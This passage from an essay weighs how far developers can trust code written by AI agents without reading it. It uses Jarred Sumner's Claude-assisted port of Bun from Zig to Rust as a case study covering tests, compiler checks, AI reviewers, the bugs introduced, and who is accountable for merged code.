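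A good track record can also justify trust. If a developer has merged 300 of an agent's changes and found no faults, the rule from the previous section suggests that the agent gets no more than about 1% of such changes wrong. But some faults may go unnoticed, and if half do, the limit is about 2%. The limit also applies only to similar tasks, and people tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. A compiler does much the same job every time, so its record is a better guide to how it will handle the next program.

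Finally, models can explain and review code. Group B needed somebody who could point out a simpler alternative to a proposed change, one that used the existing structure. A model that did this reliably would fill much of group A's role, whether or not it had a theory in Naur's sense. The best quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's AI group came from people who asked for explanations. But Kabir's readers often accepted fluent explanations that were wrong, and according to one source that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily leave a person with lasting understanding.

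### The Bun port

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. People download Bun's command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes turning 535,496 lines of Zig into a change of just over a million lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at a time. That averages 64 lines a minute, day and night, so no one person could have read it all properly.

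Sumner relied on several kinds of check:

- **The existing tests.** Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux they make about 1.4 million checks. The new version passed them all on six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.
- **The Rust compiler.** It rejects many memory errors that Zig allows, except in sections marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of the new code.
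- **Reviews by other copies of Claude.** At least two reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to find reasons why it was wrong.
- **Human reading.** Sumner read the translation guide and a lot of the code side by side with the original, and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

After the merge, the team added security reviews and a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers. By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that the new version no longer had.

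Some of those 19 faults show what the checks missed. The original code set aside storage for file names in blocks. The port used a block size of 64, which a comment in the code described as a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. In another case, a line looked almost identical in both languages, but Rust removes that kind of line from release builds, and this one contained a necessary step. Someone comparing the two versions side by side could easily miss this.

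The port is good evidence that a team can have strong reasons to believe code works without reading every line. But a translation is unusually easy to check. The old program defines the right behaviour, and Bun also had an enormous test suite, whereas few requests for new software come with either.

The Bun port is much weaker evidence against Naur. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun by hand over a year, and the port deliberately kept its structure, so anyone who understood the Zig code could largely follow the Rust and still had what Naur calls the program's theory. Most of the faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, where knowledge of the old version could mislead. The port is also only months old, while the decay in Naur's compiler example took about ten years.

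Most of this comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025. Sumner also says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released, which supports that claim but doesn't show how good the port is.

### Who answers for the code

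Sumner could not have explained every line of the port, but users knew that Sumner had decided to merge it. Sumner also held back the official release until there was more evidence and published an account of what had gone wrong. The team knew the design well enough to investigate when users reported faults. People can be accountable for code without having read all of it, just as managers have long been accountable for programs they couldn't have written.

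But they could usually find somebody who understood the program. Oertel and colleagues cite a focus group of 22 participants who saw cognitive debt mainly as the risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system they don't fully understand. A developer who merges the bookings function without reading it takes a small version of this risk. If meetings start to disappear from the calendar, the developer can apologise, restore the old version and ask an agent for a fix. But without learning how the function works, the developer has to trust the agent's explanation of what went wrong.
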